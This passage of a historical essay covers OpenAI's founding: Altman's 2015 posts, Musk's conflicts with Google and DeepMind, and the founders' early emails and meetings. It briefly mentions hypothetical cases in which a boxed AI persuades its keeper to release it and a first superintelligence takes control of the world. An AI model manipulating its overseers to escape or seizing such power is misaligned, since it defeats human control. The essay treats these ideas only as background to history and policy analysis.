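Altman doubted that his precautions would stop anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak point. He cited thought experiments in which an AI confined to a box persuades its keeper to let it out. He also wrote that nobody knew how to implement the three operating rules. He called for a large amount of technical research to begin at once, which was close to Bostrom's main recommendation.

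In Bostrom's account, the first superintelligence could shut down its competitors and control the world. The rules in Altman's third proposal would allow it only to watch them, so its owner would not gain that control. But a second, less careful developer could then build a superintelligence without the rules, and the first would do nothing to stop it. Whoever had paid for the first would also have a strong reason to break the rules, because a superintelligence that had no effect on the world would be almost useless to them. Altman said that his proposals were not nearly specific enough and that he wanted to begin a conversation.

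### Who Altman thought should build it first

Without naming anyone, Altman wrote that regulation should ideally hold back the "bad guys" and help the "good guys" to move faster. He reasoned that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence would probably be very important.

Altman never defined the good guys. He came closest when he proposed funding groups that obeyed the rules, which would make good conduct the test. He thought a lone inventor in a garage might build superintelligence, but that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely to, probably with some involvement by American companies. Some people feared that rules would let another country build it first. Altman replied that a little regulation was unlikely to cancel out the "huge head start" of American companies, and he wanted rules that slowed innovation as little as possible.

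He had noticed Google's and DeepMind's work, though he didn't mention either by name. He wrote in a footnote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, had both done better than he expected. His examples were programs that captioned photographs of complex scenes and programs that beat people at video games the software had never seen before. Google had recently announced a captioning system, and DeepMind was best known for its game-playing software.

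Neither post contains a plan for a new laboratory. Altman wrote that SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case". Still, he wanted some developers to move faster, whereas Bostrom had favoured collaboration and caution. Someone who wants the good guys to move faster, and counts himself among them, is much closer to starting his own laboratory.

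### Was Altman writing for Musk?

In her book, Hao reports that Musk's lawsuit accuses Altman of mirroring everything Musk had ever said about AI to win his trust. She went further in *AI Whistleblower*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, where she herself argued that Altman wrote the first post for "an audience of one".

Part of her evidence is that the two men used similar language. Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat, and four months later Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The interviewer placed Musk's MIT speech in 2015, but Musk gave it in October 2014, so Altman could have copied it.

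Hao's more interesting evidence is Altman's remark about the engineered virus. According to her, he had until then talked only about engineered viruses when he discussed such threats. She thinks he now needed to adopt Musk's central fear as his own, and added the remark to resolve the contradiction with his earlier statements.

The remark suggests that Altman had changed his ranking of the dangers, but we can't tell why from it. Bostrom's book could have changed his mind. The reason he gave, that a virus would be unlikely to kill everyone, is also standard among people who study threats to humanity's survival. Musk gave a similar reason when the AI researcher Timnit Gebru asked him at Stanford why he worried more about AI than climate change. Hao reports that he told her climate change was "not going to kill everyone". Two people who rank disasters this way will sound alike even if neither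 is trying to please the other.

Altman's first post leaves out several things that Musk had said and Bostrom had not. It does not mention demons or nuclear weapons, or hint that DeepMind was moving dangerously fast. Altman also disagreed with Musk about timing. His second post puts SMI "probably still decades away", although newspapers had widely reported Musk's forecast of five to ten years. If Altman had been copying Musk to win him over, he might have echoed his urgency. On the other hand, the second post's call for regulation is closer to Musk's speech at MIT than to Bostrom's book, which recommended mainly research and collaboration.

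This comparison suggests that Altman's arguments about the danger more likely came from Bostrom. It doesn't show why Altman published them, because someone who wanted to impress Musk could also have drawn on Bostrom's book, which Musk had recommended.

Altman thanked several people for reading his drafts. One was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. (Altman later credited Yudkowsky with a part in the decision to start OpenAI.) Another was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had written about MIRI's arguments. Altman gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI and then left to co-found its competitor Anthropic. He was asking for criticism from people who knew the arguments well, which suggests that he wanted to get the subject right, but he would have had the same reason to ask them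 if he hoped to impress a well-informed billionaire such as Musk.

Amodei came to distrust Altman. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a later chapter of Hao's book, reports that Amodei thought that Altman compulsively told people what they wanted to hear to get their agreement, and that this could endanger humanity. This makes Hao's reading of the 2015 post more plausible. But Amodei formed that opinion while working at OpenAI, years after he had read the drafts, and his company now competes with Altman's. His complaint is about Altman's character, and he cannot attest to what Altman privately believed in February 2015.

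Hao also points to a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted the saying that the most successful people "build religions" and commented that the best way to do so seemed to be to build a company. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she said that Altman later gave OpenAI a compelling mission because he could not match Google's money or early start. The post shows that Altman understood how useful a mission could be for attracting people before he wrote about the dangers of AI, but he could also have believed in OpenAI's mission.

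Altman was interested in AI before the warnings, having worked in the Stanford laboratory as a student about ten years earlier. In the first post he remembered his adviser's excitement at brain research suggesting that all intelligence might depend on a single algorithm. His memories of that time are about building AI, and he mentions no fear of extinction. If Hao is right that Altman had previously worried about viruses, the warnings probably gave him a reason to think that AI, which already excited him, was dangerous and urgent.

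Musk may also have influenced Altman in a way that involved no deceit. Altman often said that Musk had been a childhood hero. After Musk showed him around the SpaceX factory, Altman wrote that the certainty on Musk's face when he talked about Mars had become his benchmark for conviction. People often sincerely adopt the concerns of someone they admire.

Altman's biographers had different levels of access to him. He said he had taken part in only two books, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and one by Ashlee Vance, according to Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). Hagey could therefore ask him about his reasons, but Hao could not. However, anything he told a biographer about 2015 was recalled after OpenAI had become famous, and Hao's account depends heavily on people who had fallen out with him.

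The order of events is consistent with both readings. Altman published his posts after Bostrom's book and Musk's speeches, so either could have influenced him. Hao says Altman was already trying to recruit Musk when he wrote the first post, but the published emails start too late to confirm or refute this. A private note from 2014 in which Altman worried about superintelligence would be strong evidence against her reading, and a message from early 2015 about how to interest Musk would be strong evidence for it.

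Without either, it seems more likely than not that Altman believed the danger was real. His posts contain too many doubts, and too much disagreement with Musk about timing, to be only flattery. But he may well have chosen his opening line with Musk in mind.

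## Why did Google and DeepMind become the rivals they feared?

Altman's posts did not name DeepMind, but Musk had been dealing with the company since 2012. He invested in it, tried to stop Google from buying it, and in 2015 hosted the first meeting of the board meant to oversee its work. By the end of that year he distrusted both Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Larry Page, who had bought it for Google. Much of the evidence comes from Musk, and the writers who have reconstructed these years disagree about when some of the main events happened.

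### DeepMind's founders had the same fear

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, traces DeepMind back to the same circle of people who worried about superintelligence. In 2010 Hassabis and his two co-founders were seeking money to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, and Thiel and his firm agreed to invest £1.4 million. The founders believed that because they understood the risks, they were uniquely placed to protect the world from them. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three, saw no contradiction between building AGI and worrying about its risks. He expected huge benefits from the technology and wanted to reduce its dangers without stopping it.

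DeepMind's founders had gone from fearing AI to building it five years before OpenAI's founders did. This makes it harder to explain OpenAI's founding only by the fear of losing control of AI, because the world already seemed to have a laboratory whose leaders took the danger seriously. A second laboratory made sense to someone who thought DeepMind's leaders were not careful enough, did not trust Google with what they might build, or wanted to build it himself.

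Musk met Hassabis at a conference organised by Thiel's investment fund. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography *Elon Musk*, Isaacson (2023) writes that Musk said nothing for almost a minute when Hassabis added AI to the list of threats to humanity. Metz and colleagues also describe him as speechless. Isaacson quotes Hassabis on the visit, so this part of the account does not depend only on Musk's memory.

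A few weeks later, according to Isaacson, Musk described DeepMind to Page, an old friend at whose house he often stayed. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), tells the story from the company's side. According to a *Book review* on the online forum LessWrong, Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which may have helped prompt Google's purchase. Metz and colleagues put more weight on a demonstration in which Page watched DeepMind's software play video games. Both could be true. If so, Musk, who had invested to keep watch on DeepMind, helped bring it to the attention of the buyer he least wanted.

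### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began to pay extraordinary prices for AI researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, showed that a neural network could recognise common objects in pictures with surprising accuracy. They then put themselves up for auction. DeepMind soon dropped out, followed by Microsoft. The three stopped the auction at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google, even though the Chinese company Baidu was still bidding.

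DeepMind could not compete at such prices, and Thiel had decided against investing more. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis and his co-founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI work. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. Mallaby instead writes that they turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both reasons may well have mattered to Hassabis.

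Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. According to Isaacson, he and his friend Luke Nosek, an investor, tried to raise money to block the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet. Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Mallaby says Musk was trying to buy DeepMind himself. The LessWrong reviewer found little in the book about why DeepMind turned Musk down. The reviewer thinks Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and doubts that Musk could have raised the money.

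Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million, while Fortune (2023) gives $500 million in its summary of Isaacson's book. Musk made a profit but lost his stake and any influence that came with it.

Musk's remark about Larry Page sounds like fear of concentrated power, and if he made it when Isaacson says he did, he had that fear before he published any of his 2014 warnings. But he could have meant that no single person should control AI, or that Page in particular should not. His attempt to buy DeepMind suggests that he objected mostly to Page, since a purchase would have put one billionaire in control instead of another. Musk may have intended to hold DeepMind in trust for humanity, but Mallaby is sceptical. He writes that a year later Musk was still bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't.

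### The ethics board that met once

Google's concession on oversight led to a board that included Musk. Isaacson calls it a "safety council" and says it met only once, at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, attended, along with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and a few others. Musk concluded that the council was worthless. Three of the five people Isaacson names worked for Google, so the board was not obviously the independent body that DeepMind's founders had asked for. The board also had no stake in DeepMind, which Google wholly owned.

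The sources disagree about the date of the meeting. Isaacson writes that Musk's disappointment with it led him to host dinners about how to counter Google, and then to raise the danger with President Obama in May 2015, which would put the meeting in the spring of 2015 or earlier. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to three people familiar with the meeting, date it to 14 August 2015 and place it in a conference room just outside Musk's office. Their date is probably right, because it is exact and comes from several sources, whereas Isaacson gives no date and may have followed Musk's memory of the order of events.

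If the meeting took place in August, it cannot have prompted Altman's proposal for a new laboratory, which he sent Musk on 25 May. In June Altman suggested Musk as one of five people to govern it, so Musk would have heard DeepMind's plans while discussing a competitor with Altman. Hassabis later felt betrayed. Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong review, writes that Musk and Hoffman came to SpaceX as invited guests, listened, and then used what they had heard "to double-cross him". Hoffman later joined OpenAI's board.

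The idea for OpenAI did not come from the meeting, so Hassabis has a better case that Musk concealed his plans than that he stole any. The timeline also suggests another explanation for the board's failure, which Musk took as a sign that Google was not serious. DeepMind could hardly go on sharing confidential plans with people who were starting a competing laboratory, so Google would have had a reason to stop the meetings even if it had set up the board in good faith.

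Isaacson quotes Musk as saying that Obama "got it" but was not going to act. Musk repeated at the trial that he had gone to warn Obama about AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

"The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," Musk told the jury, according to Reuters. A speciesist is someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page used the word, he said, when Musk called that insane. Musk said he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and settled on an open-source non-profit.

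Isaacson dates the quarrel to Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, California, in 2013. Metz and colleagues place it at his 44th birthday party, also in Napa Valley, in July 2015. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk testified that the conversation took place in 2015. The later date has better support, since two guests at the 2015 party spoke to Metz and colleagues. But Musk and Page may have had the same argument more than once, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house.

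If Page and Musk did fall out in 2013, they made up. Page told the interviewer Charlie Rose in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity". In a 2015 biography of Musk, quoted in Fortune (2023), Page joked that Musk was "kind of homeless" and emailed him to ask for a bed. The Mars remark also makes it harder to believe that Page did not care whether humanity survived, although he might have admired the plan and still thought that intelligent machines would be worthy successors.

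Neither date supports Musk's claim that the insult is the reason OpenAI exists. If Page insulted him in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory about six weeks earlier and Musk had shown some interest, so the quarrel could have persuaded Musk to commit but could not have given Altman the idea. If Page insulted him in 2013, that might explain why Musk tried to keep DeepMind from Google, but Musk then went about two years without founding a laboratory, until Altman suggested one.

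Page does not seem to have given a public account of his own. Recent coverage, such as Business Today's *Larry Page once wanted Elon Musk to inherit his billions*, still relies on Musk for what Page said about AI. The guests' accounts are therefore the only known check on Musk's story, and the version that Metz and colleagues published is a little kinder to Page. In that version, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Page then called him a "specieist" in front of some other guests, so Musk did not invent the insult.

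In Isaacson's account, Page asked why a machine's consciousness should be worth less than a person's if it was equally real, and thought Musk was being sentimental. Page's opinions were close to some that Altman had published a few months before. Altman had also written about merging with machines and about extinction as a stage of evolution, though he wanted people to resist extinction.

Page's view was about what is valuable, and it doesn't imply that AI developers can be careless. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi might not be conscious, and if it replaced humanity, everything Page cared about might be lost too, so he had his own reasons to want the control problem solved. Musk could still reasonably worry that a man who did not much mind whether humans were replaced would take fewer precautions against it.

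Page and Musk stopped speaking soon after the 2015 party, according to Metz and colleagues. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him later, because Musk had hired Sutskever from Google for OpenAI.

### How far ahead was Google in 2015?

Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, and that there was "no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He exaggerated, but Google's position was very strong. It employed Hinton and Sutskever as well as DeepMind's researchers, and its promise of computing power had probably helped persuade Hassabis to sell DeepMind.

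DeepMind's best-known result was software that learned to play Atari video games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The software received the raw pixels on the screen, with no description of the game's objects or how to play. It tried different moves, and a neural network gradually learned which ones led to a higher score. Early on it went months without winning a game of Pong, as Hassabis recalled in The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026).

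The result impressed people interested in AGI because one method could learn several games, whereas earlier programs usually depended on rules that programmers had written for a single game. But the network had to learn each game separately, and Atari games are unusually easy to learn from because they keep score and a program can lose thousands of times with almost no consequences. The network was still far from an AI system that could do most intellectual work.

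The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, by contrast, claims that DeepMind had done nothing of note when Google bought it. That is unfair to the Atari work, although DeepMind's most famous results came later. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, a feat most researchers had thought was about ten years away. The public could not have known this in 2015, but Musk may have known more than most people because he had heard DeepMind's plans at SpaceX.

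Other companies were spending heavily too. Microsoft and Baidu had bid for Hinton's team, and Facebook had tried to buy DeepMind. In November 2015, when OpenAI's founders were discussing how much funding to announce, Musk evidently did not think Google was the only company with money to spend. He warned in an email, included in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook were spending.

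Google's computing advantage may also have mattered less at the time than it did afterwards. OpenAI's leaders later argued by email that an academic lab could once compete with Google, because a large computer cluster let researchers run more experiments but could not make a single big experiment run much faster.

It was reasonable to fear Google's lead, but only someone who expected AGI soon had good reason to think it an emergency. If AGI was decades away, as Altman had written in March 2015, Google's competitors had plenty of time to catch up, and researchers could change employers. Musk had privately predicted serious danger within five to ten years. If he was right and takeoff was fast, the company ahead in 2015 might well have stayed ahead until it was too late for anyone else to catch up.

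### Was Google careless about losing control?

The founders had several complaints about Google and often did not distinguish between them. Musk complained that Page did not take the danger of human extinction seriously. This complaint rests almost entirely on what Page said in private conversations about the far future. None of the accounts of their quarrel mentions an unsafe experiment or a precaution that Google's researchers refused to take.

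In a private Edge comment in November 2014, Musk credited the leading AI companies with serious efforts at safety. He doubted that those efforts would be enough, but this was a worry about the difficulty of the control problem, which would apply to any laboratory, including his own. If he already thought in 2013 that Page was reckless, it is odd that he gave the companies so much credit a year later.

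DeepMind could point out that it was Hassabis who had warned Musk about superintelligence, and that its founders had made a safety board a condition of the sale to Google. According to the LessWrong review, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board. Hassabis hoped to reduce the danger by bringing the best AI developers together in a single team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. This was closer to the collaboration Bostrom recommended than a second laboratory was, because a single team would not have to race a competitor.

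The company's later record is mixed, but it suggests some concern about AI's risks. In 2017 DeepMind hired Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, to work on the ethics of AI. In 2021 his team warned that language models could spread bias and false information and lead users to trust them as if they were people, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a Chinese-language account of his career. In May 2026 Hassabis said the public was "right to be concerned" about AI safety, and he supported regular independent tests of what AI systems can do. He has also proposed an independent body, modelled on the regulator of American stockbrokers, to oversee the most advanced systems, according to Kim's *Sand vs. protein*. Kim doubts that company-led regulation would be enough.

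This is evidence against the idea that DeepMind's early talk of safety was only a way to win over investors. But most of it came after OpenAI's founding, so it can't show what Musk and Altman should have believed in 2015.

### Would Google have too much power?

DeepMind had a much weaker answer to the complaint about power. However careful its researchers were, Google could overrule them, and Hassabis had once thought that independence was the best protection. After the sale, DeepMind depended on promises from Google. The most important was an oversight board, which apparently met once.

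The ban on military use did not last either. According to Huxiu, Google has since agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, contrary to the condition that DeepMind's founders set in 2014. Nobody knew in 2015 that this would happen, but someone worried about concentration of power would have predicted something like it. Fiercer competition has also put pressure on Google, so its conduct in 2026 doesn't reliably show what it would have done without rivals.

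However, the complaint about power applies to any single owner, and Musk did not apply it consistently, since he had tried to buy DeepMind himself. The LessWrong reviewer finds his fear of corporate control strange now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and wonders whether he was worried about Google in particular. Savitt implied more harshly at the trial that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt's job was to discredit Musk, but Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind fits that description.

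### Could Hassabis be trusted?

Musk's distrust of Hassabis was personal, and he offered poor evidence for it. According to Mallaby, he called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. The LessWrong review dates Musk's dislike to 2014, after Hassabis had rejected his offer and sold DeepMind to Google. The timing suggests injured pride, but Musk had also begged Hassabis to keep AI away from Page, and if he truly feared Page, he would have thought less of Hassabis for selling to Page's company.

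Hassabis gave people some reason to worry about his ambitions. Mallaby writes that he imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre to build safe superintelligence. This would have avoided a race, but it would also have left a few people, probably led by Hassabis, in charge of the most powerful technology in history. The plan could appeal to someone worried mainly about losing control of AI, but someone who feared concentration of power would object even if Hassabis were completely honest.

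People who have worked or competed with Hassabis tend to speak better of his character. His colleague David Silver told Mallaby that Hassabis sincerely hated the idea of manipulating people, although he was so charismatic that he could hardly help influencing them. Dario Amodei, who came to distrust Altman, considers Hassabis a role model, according to Semafor's *AI industry's tight-knit leadership class reinforced*. But Hassabis was reportedly an early investor in Amodei's company, Anthropic, so Amodei is not a neutral judge.

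Brockman, who testified against Musk, had a simpler objection that did not depend on anyone's character. According to The Mendocino Voice, he recalled Musk saying that Hassabis should not be allowed to become the "Dictator of AGI". Brockman agreed, and thought Musk should not be allowed to become one either.

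## How did the founders reason from "AI is dangerous" to "we should build it"?

Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. The full text appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that republishes emails from court records. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

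He then asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn as much as they might at a successful start-up. The project would obey and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

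### What the May email took from the warnings

Like Altman, Bostrom saw almost no chance that everyone would refrain from building superintelligence. But even if nobody can stop AI, governments might still slow the work down, and developers might agree to take more care. Altman had asked for rules of this kind less than three months earlier, when he also thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away. In the email, he went straight from the claim that AI couldn't be stopped to the question of who should build it.

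The claim about Google is only partly Bostrom's. Bostrom had argued that the first project to succeed might decide the future for everyone, so his readers had good reason to care who it was. But he hadn't explained why Google would be a worse winner than anybody else, and neither had Altman in his blog posts. Altman gave no reason in the email either, perhaps because he knew that Musk already had several. Facebook or Baidu would have satisfied his wish as he worded it, so he presumably meant somebody he trusted more than Google. That argument depends on a comparison between Google and the new laboratory, which he didn't make.

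Altman, whose job was to bet on small teams, judged for himself that Y Combinator could hire the best people in the field. Nothing in the warnings suggested it. His comparison with the Manhattan Project is also strange for his purpose. A government at war ran the Manhattan Project, while Altman's project would be private. Bostrom had also used the Manhattan Project as an example of people hurrying to beat a competitor who turned out not to be close, whereas Altman's project would begin well behind a competitor that certainly existed.

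The non-profit structure is the part of the plan closest to Bostrom's advice that developers commit early to benefiting everyone. The promise to support regulation follows Altman's posts. Both would make a new laboratory better than an ordinary company, but neither is a reason to start another laboratory.

Altman did not use the word "safety" in the May email or mention the control problem. He also left out the race effect, as he had in his first blog post. He left the danger of AI implicit, as the reason anyone would want to stop it.

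### The plan of 24 June

A month later Altman sent Musk a numbered plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. Altman had a spare building in Mountain View and wanted to start with seven to ten people. Their mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest.

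In May, Altman had wanted someone other than Google to be first, and now he wanted to be first himself. A counterweight can work without winning, as long as it is strong enough that Google can't ignore it. Aiming to be first makes more sense for someone who expected a fast takeoff or wanted to beat Google anyway. Altman may also have thought that talented people would not leave good jobs to come second.

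"Individual empowerment" addresses the fear of concentrated power but does little about loss of control, because an AI that pursues the wrong goal is dangerous even if everybody has a copy. In the email, Altman offered no argument for his view that spreading AI widely was the safest course. The view did not come from Bostrom, who doubted that several AIs would keep one another in check.

His plan for running the laboratory also fits poorly with that aim. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The newsletter's copy omits the last three names, but the version in Musk's court exhibits includes them. All five had made their names in technology, and none was an AI researcher.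 Five people are better than one, but letting a small group of wealthy Americans decide how to use the first AGI is still a striking concentration of power.

The board never took that form. Gates, who had publicly recommended Bostrom's book, seems to have had little interest in the laboratory. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered Brockman's testimony, report that Musk told Brockman he had asked Gates for a donation four times and that Gates had not even visited the office. By November Altman was planning a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, which would later elect two outsiders.

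Altman also wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement", a programmer's expression for something that a system supports fully from the start. This concern clearly came from the warnings, but the June plan included none of the specific precautions he had listed in March. That is partly excusable, because a laboratory with no staff had nothing dangerous to guard. Still, he wrote only one general sentence about safety, though he had already thought about the building, the pay and how often Musk might visit.

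Altman planned to pay researchers a competitive salary and give them shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. It would have helped a little with safety, because a researcher paid this way would have lost less by delaying a risky system than one who owned shares in the laboratory.

### The letter Altman held back

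The last item in the June email is about a "regulation letter" that Altman evidently intended to publish. He thought they should wait until the laboratory was under way, then release the letter with a message saying that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what limits the world needed for safety. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

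There is a decent argument for waiting, because someone who asks for rules on AGI while building it is harder to dismiss than an investor who blogs about it. If Altman expected the laboratory to start within months, the delay would have done little harm, particularly if he still thought the danger was decades away.

In his posts, Altman had presented regulation as the main response to the danger. By June he was proposing to call for it only after the laboratory existed. His suggested message would have implied that building the laboratory had led him to think about limits, although he had published his thoughts on them months before. An early call for strict rules might have put off the researchers he hoped to recruit, but he did not give that as a reason for waiting. Someone whose main fear was loss of control would probably have wanted the letter out as soon as possible, or at least have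 worried about the delay.

Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

### The dinner at the Rosewood

Greg Brockman came to the project through his own interest in safety. At Stripe he had run a weekly reading group on the long-term future of AI, as he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He decided that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career. When he was leaving Stripe in 2015, he told Altman he wanted to work on AI, and Altman said he was thinking of the same thing.

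In *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman recalls that Altman asked him in June what he planned to do next. Brockman said he would start an AI company within a year. Altman told him about the Y Combinator laboratory, whose purpose was "to build safe human-level AI". Brockman admired the ambition at least as much as the caution, and he decided at that moment that Altman was the right partner because so few people had the audacity to attempt it openly.

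About a month later Altman arranged a dinner in Menlo Park. Metz and colleagues place it in a private room at the Rosewood, a hotel near the offices of Silicon Valley's big investors. One of Brockman's accounts implies it was in July, but another dates it to August 2015. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman attended, along with Dario Amodei, the neural network researcher Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, who had been writing about the control problem, and a few others. So at least some of the guests knew the arguments about loss of control well.

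According to Brockman, they discussed the state of the field, how far off human-level AI was and what it would take to get there. Most of the conversation was about what kind of organisation could best ensure that AI was beneficial. He gives their reasoning in steps:

1. The organisation had to be a non-profit, so that no other incentive would dilute its mission.
2. It had to be at the cutting edge of research. Here he quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it.
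3. It would therefore need the best AI researchers in the world.
4. So could they create such a laboratory from scratch? They concluded that this was "not obviously impossible".

The weak point is the claim that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge. One can defend it on the grounds that people who build the most advanced systems understand them best, that other developers listen to them, and that some safety problems may be visible only in advanced systems. But an organisation could also make AI more beneficial by studying the control problem, advising governments or inspecting other companies' work, which would require expertise but not the strongest AI. Kay's saying is about the advantages of inventing things, not about whether one more inventor makes a dangerous invention safer.

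The guests' conclusion was also about feasibility. Brockman does not record anyone asking whether a new competitor would make Google hurry, though his account is short and they may have discussed whether they should go ahead. In his other post he writes that Musk and Altman arrived with a "crisp vision" of building safe AI for the benefit of humanity. This fits the June email, in which the two had already agreed on the mission. The dinner seems to have been a test of whether the plan was feasible and a way to find people to carry it out. Altman drove Brockman home, and Brockman offered to work on the project full-time.

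Brockman later gave a less flattering account in court, saying that Musk arrived an hour late, according to Lopatto and Lawler. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports that the first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman's blog post describes Musk as inquisitive and a good listener, and does not mention Hassabis or DeepMind.

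Both versions may be accurate, but Brockman had a different reason for telling each. He wrote the post while working with Musk and hiring researchers, some of them from Google. He testified as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, where it helped him if jurors saw Musk as obsessed with a competitor. The question about Hassabis is still believable, because it resembles what Musk wrote about DeepMind in private emails soon afterwards.

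Sebastian Mallaby, DeepMind's historian, told Persuasion that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about safety and being safer than DeepMind, which he called "a competitive safety thing". Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) instead attributes the founding largely to a desire to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. Mallaby overstates his case with "all", since Altman's May email is about who develops AGI first. But he describes the founders' mixed motives better than Axios does, because they wanted to beat DeepMind partly by being the more responsible laboratory. People in that position may find it hard to tell whether they want AI to be safe or want to be the ones who make it safe.

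### Google's lead was also a reason not to start

Altman testified at the trial that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead that it seemed hopeless (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed in a deposition that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015 (PC Gamer, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*).

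Altman's confident emails of May and June show no sign of this doubt. But he was trying to interest Musk, so he was unlikely to stress that the project might be hopeless. The guests' verdict of "not obviously impossible" also suggests that they had seriously considered whether it was impossible. Altman's memory is probably accurate on this point, even though successful founders like to say that their projects looked hopeless at first.

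His testimony shows a problem with the argument for building a counterweight to Google. The further ahead Google was, the more reason there was to want a counterweight, but the less likely it was that a new laboratory could become one. The plan therefore made sense only if Google's lead was large enough to be dangerous but could still be closed.

Altman also testified that he and the other founders did not think any one person should be in charge of AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). This view matches the "distributed" future in his June email, so he did not invent it for the trial. But it also suited his defence, which portrayed Musk as the one who wanted sole control.

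The founders do not seem to have thought hard in 2015 about what their own success would mean. Altman proposed to build the first AGI but said very little about what five people would do with it. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk and Altman that they had been careless about what control would mean for the world. Because the idea had seemed so hubristic, they wrote, "we have not been seriously considering the implications of success". They were explaining a mistake in a negotiation that year, but their words also apply to the 2015 plan.

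### What else could they have done?

The alternative was regulation, which both men had publicly recommended. Musk says he sought it in his disputed conversation with President Obama. According to Axios, he also testified that he talked about the danger to "anyone and everyone" and that his brother called it a buzzkill.

Even if Musk's account is right, it does not show that regulation had failed. His biographer dates the conversation to May 2015, the same month Altman proposed the laboratory. Governments seldom regulate anything within three months of a blog post or a few weeks of a conversation. A founder who expected disaster within five years might reasonably have refused to wait, but Altman had no such forecast. The founders could also have built a laboratory and campaigned for rules at the same time. Altman's emails suggest he intended to do both, starting with the laboratory.

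Bostrom most wanted safety research, and Musk had pledged $10 million for it in January. By May it was too early to know whether the grants would produce anything useful. Altman does not compare a new laboratory with a larger programme of grants in either of his emails, and Brockman does not mention such a comparison in his account of the dinner.

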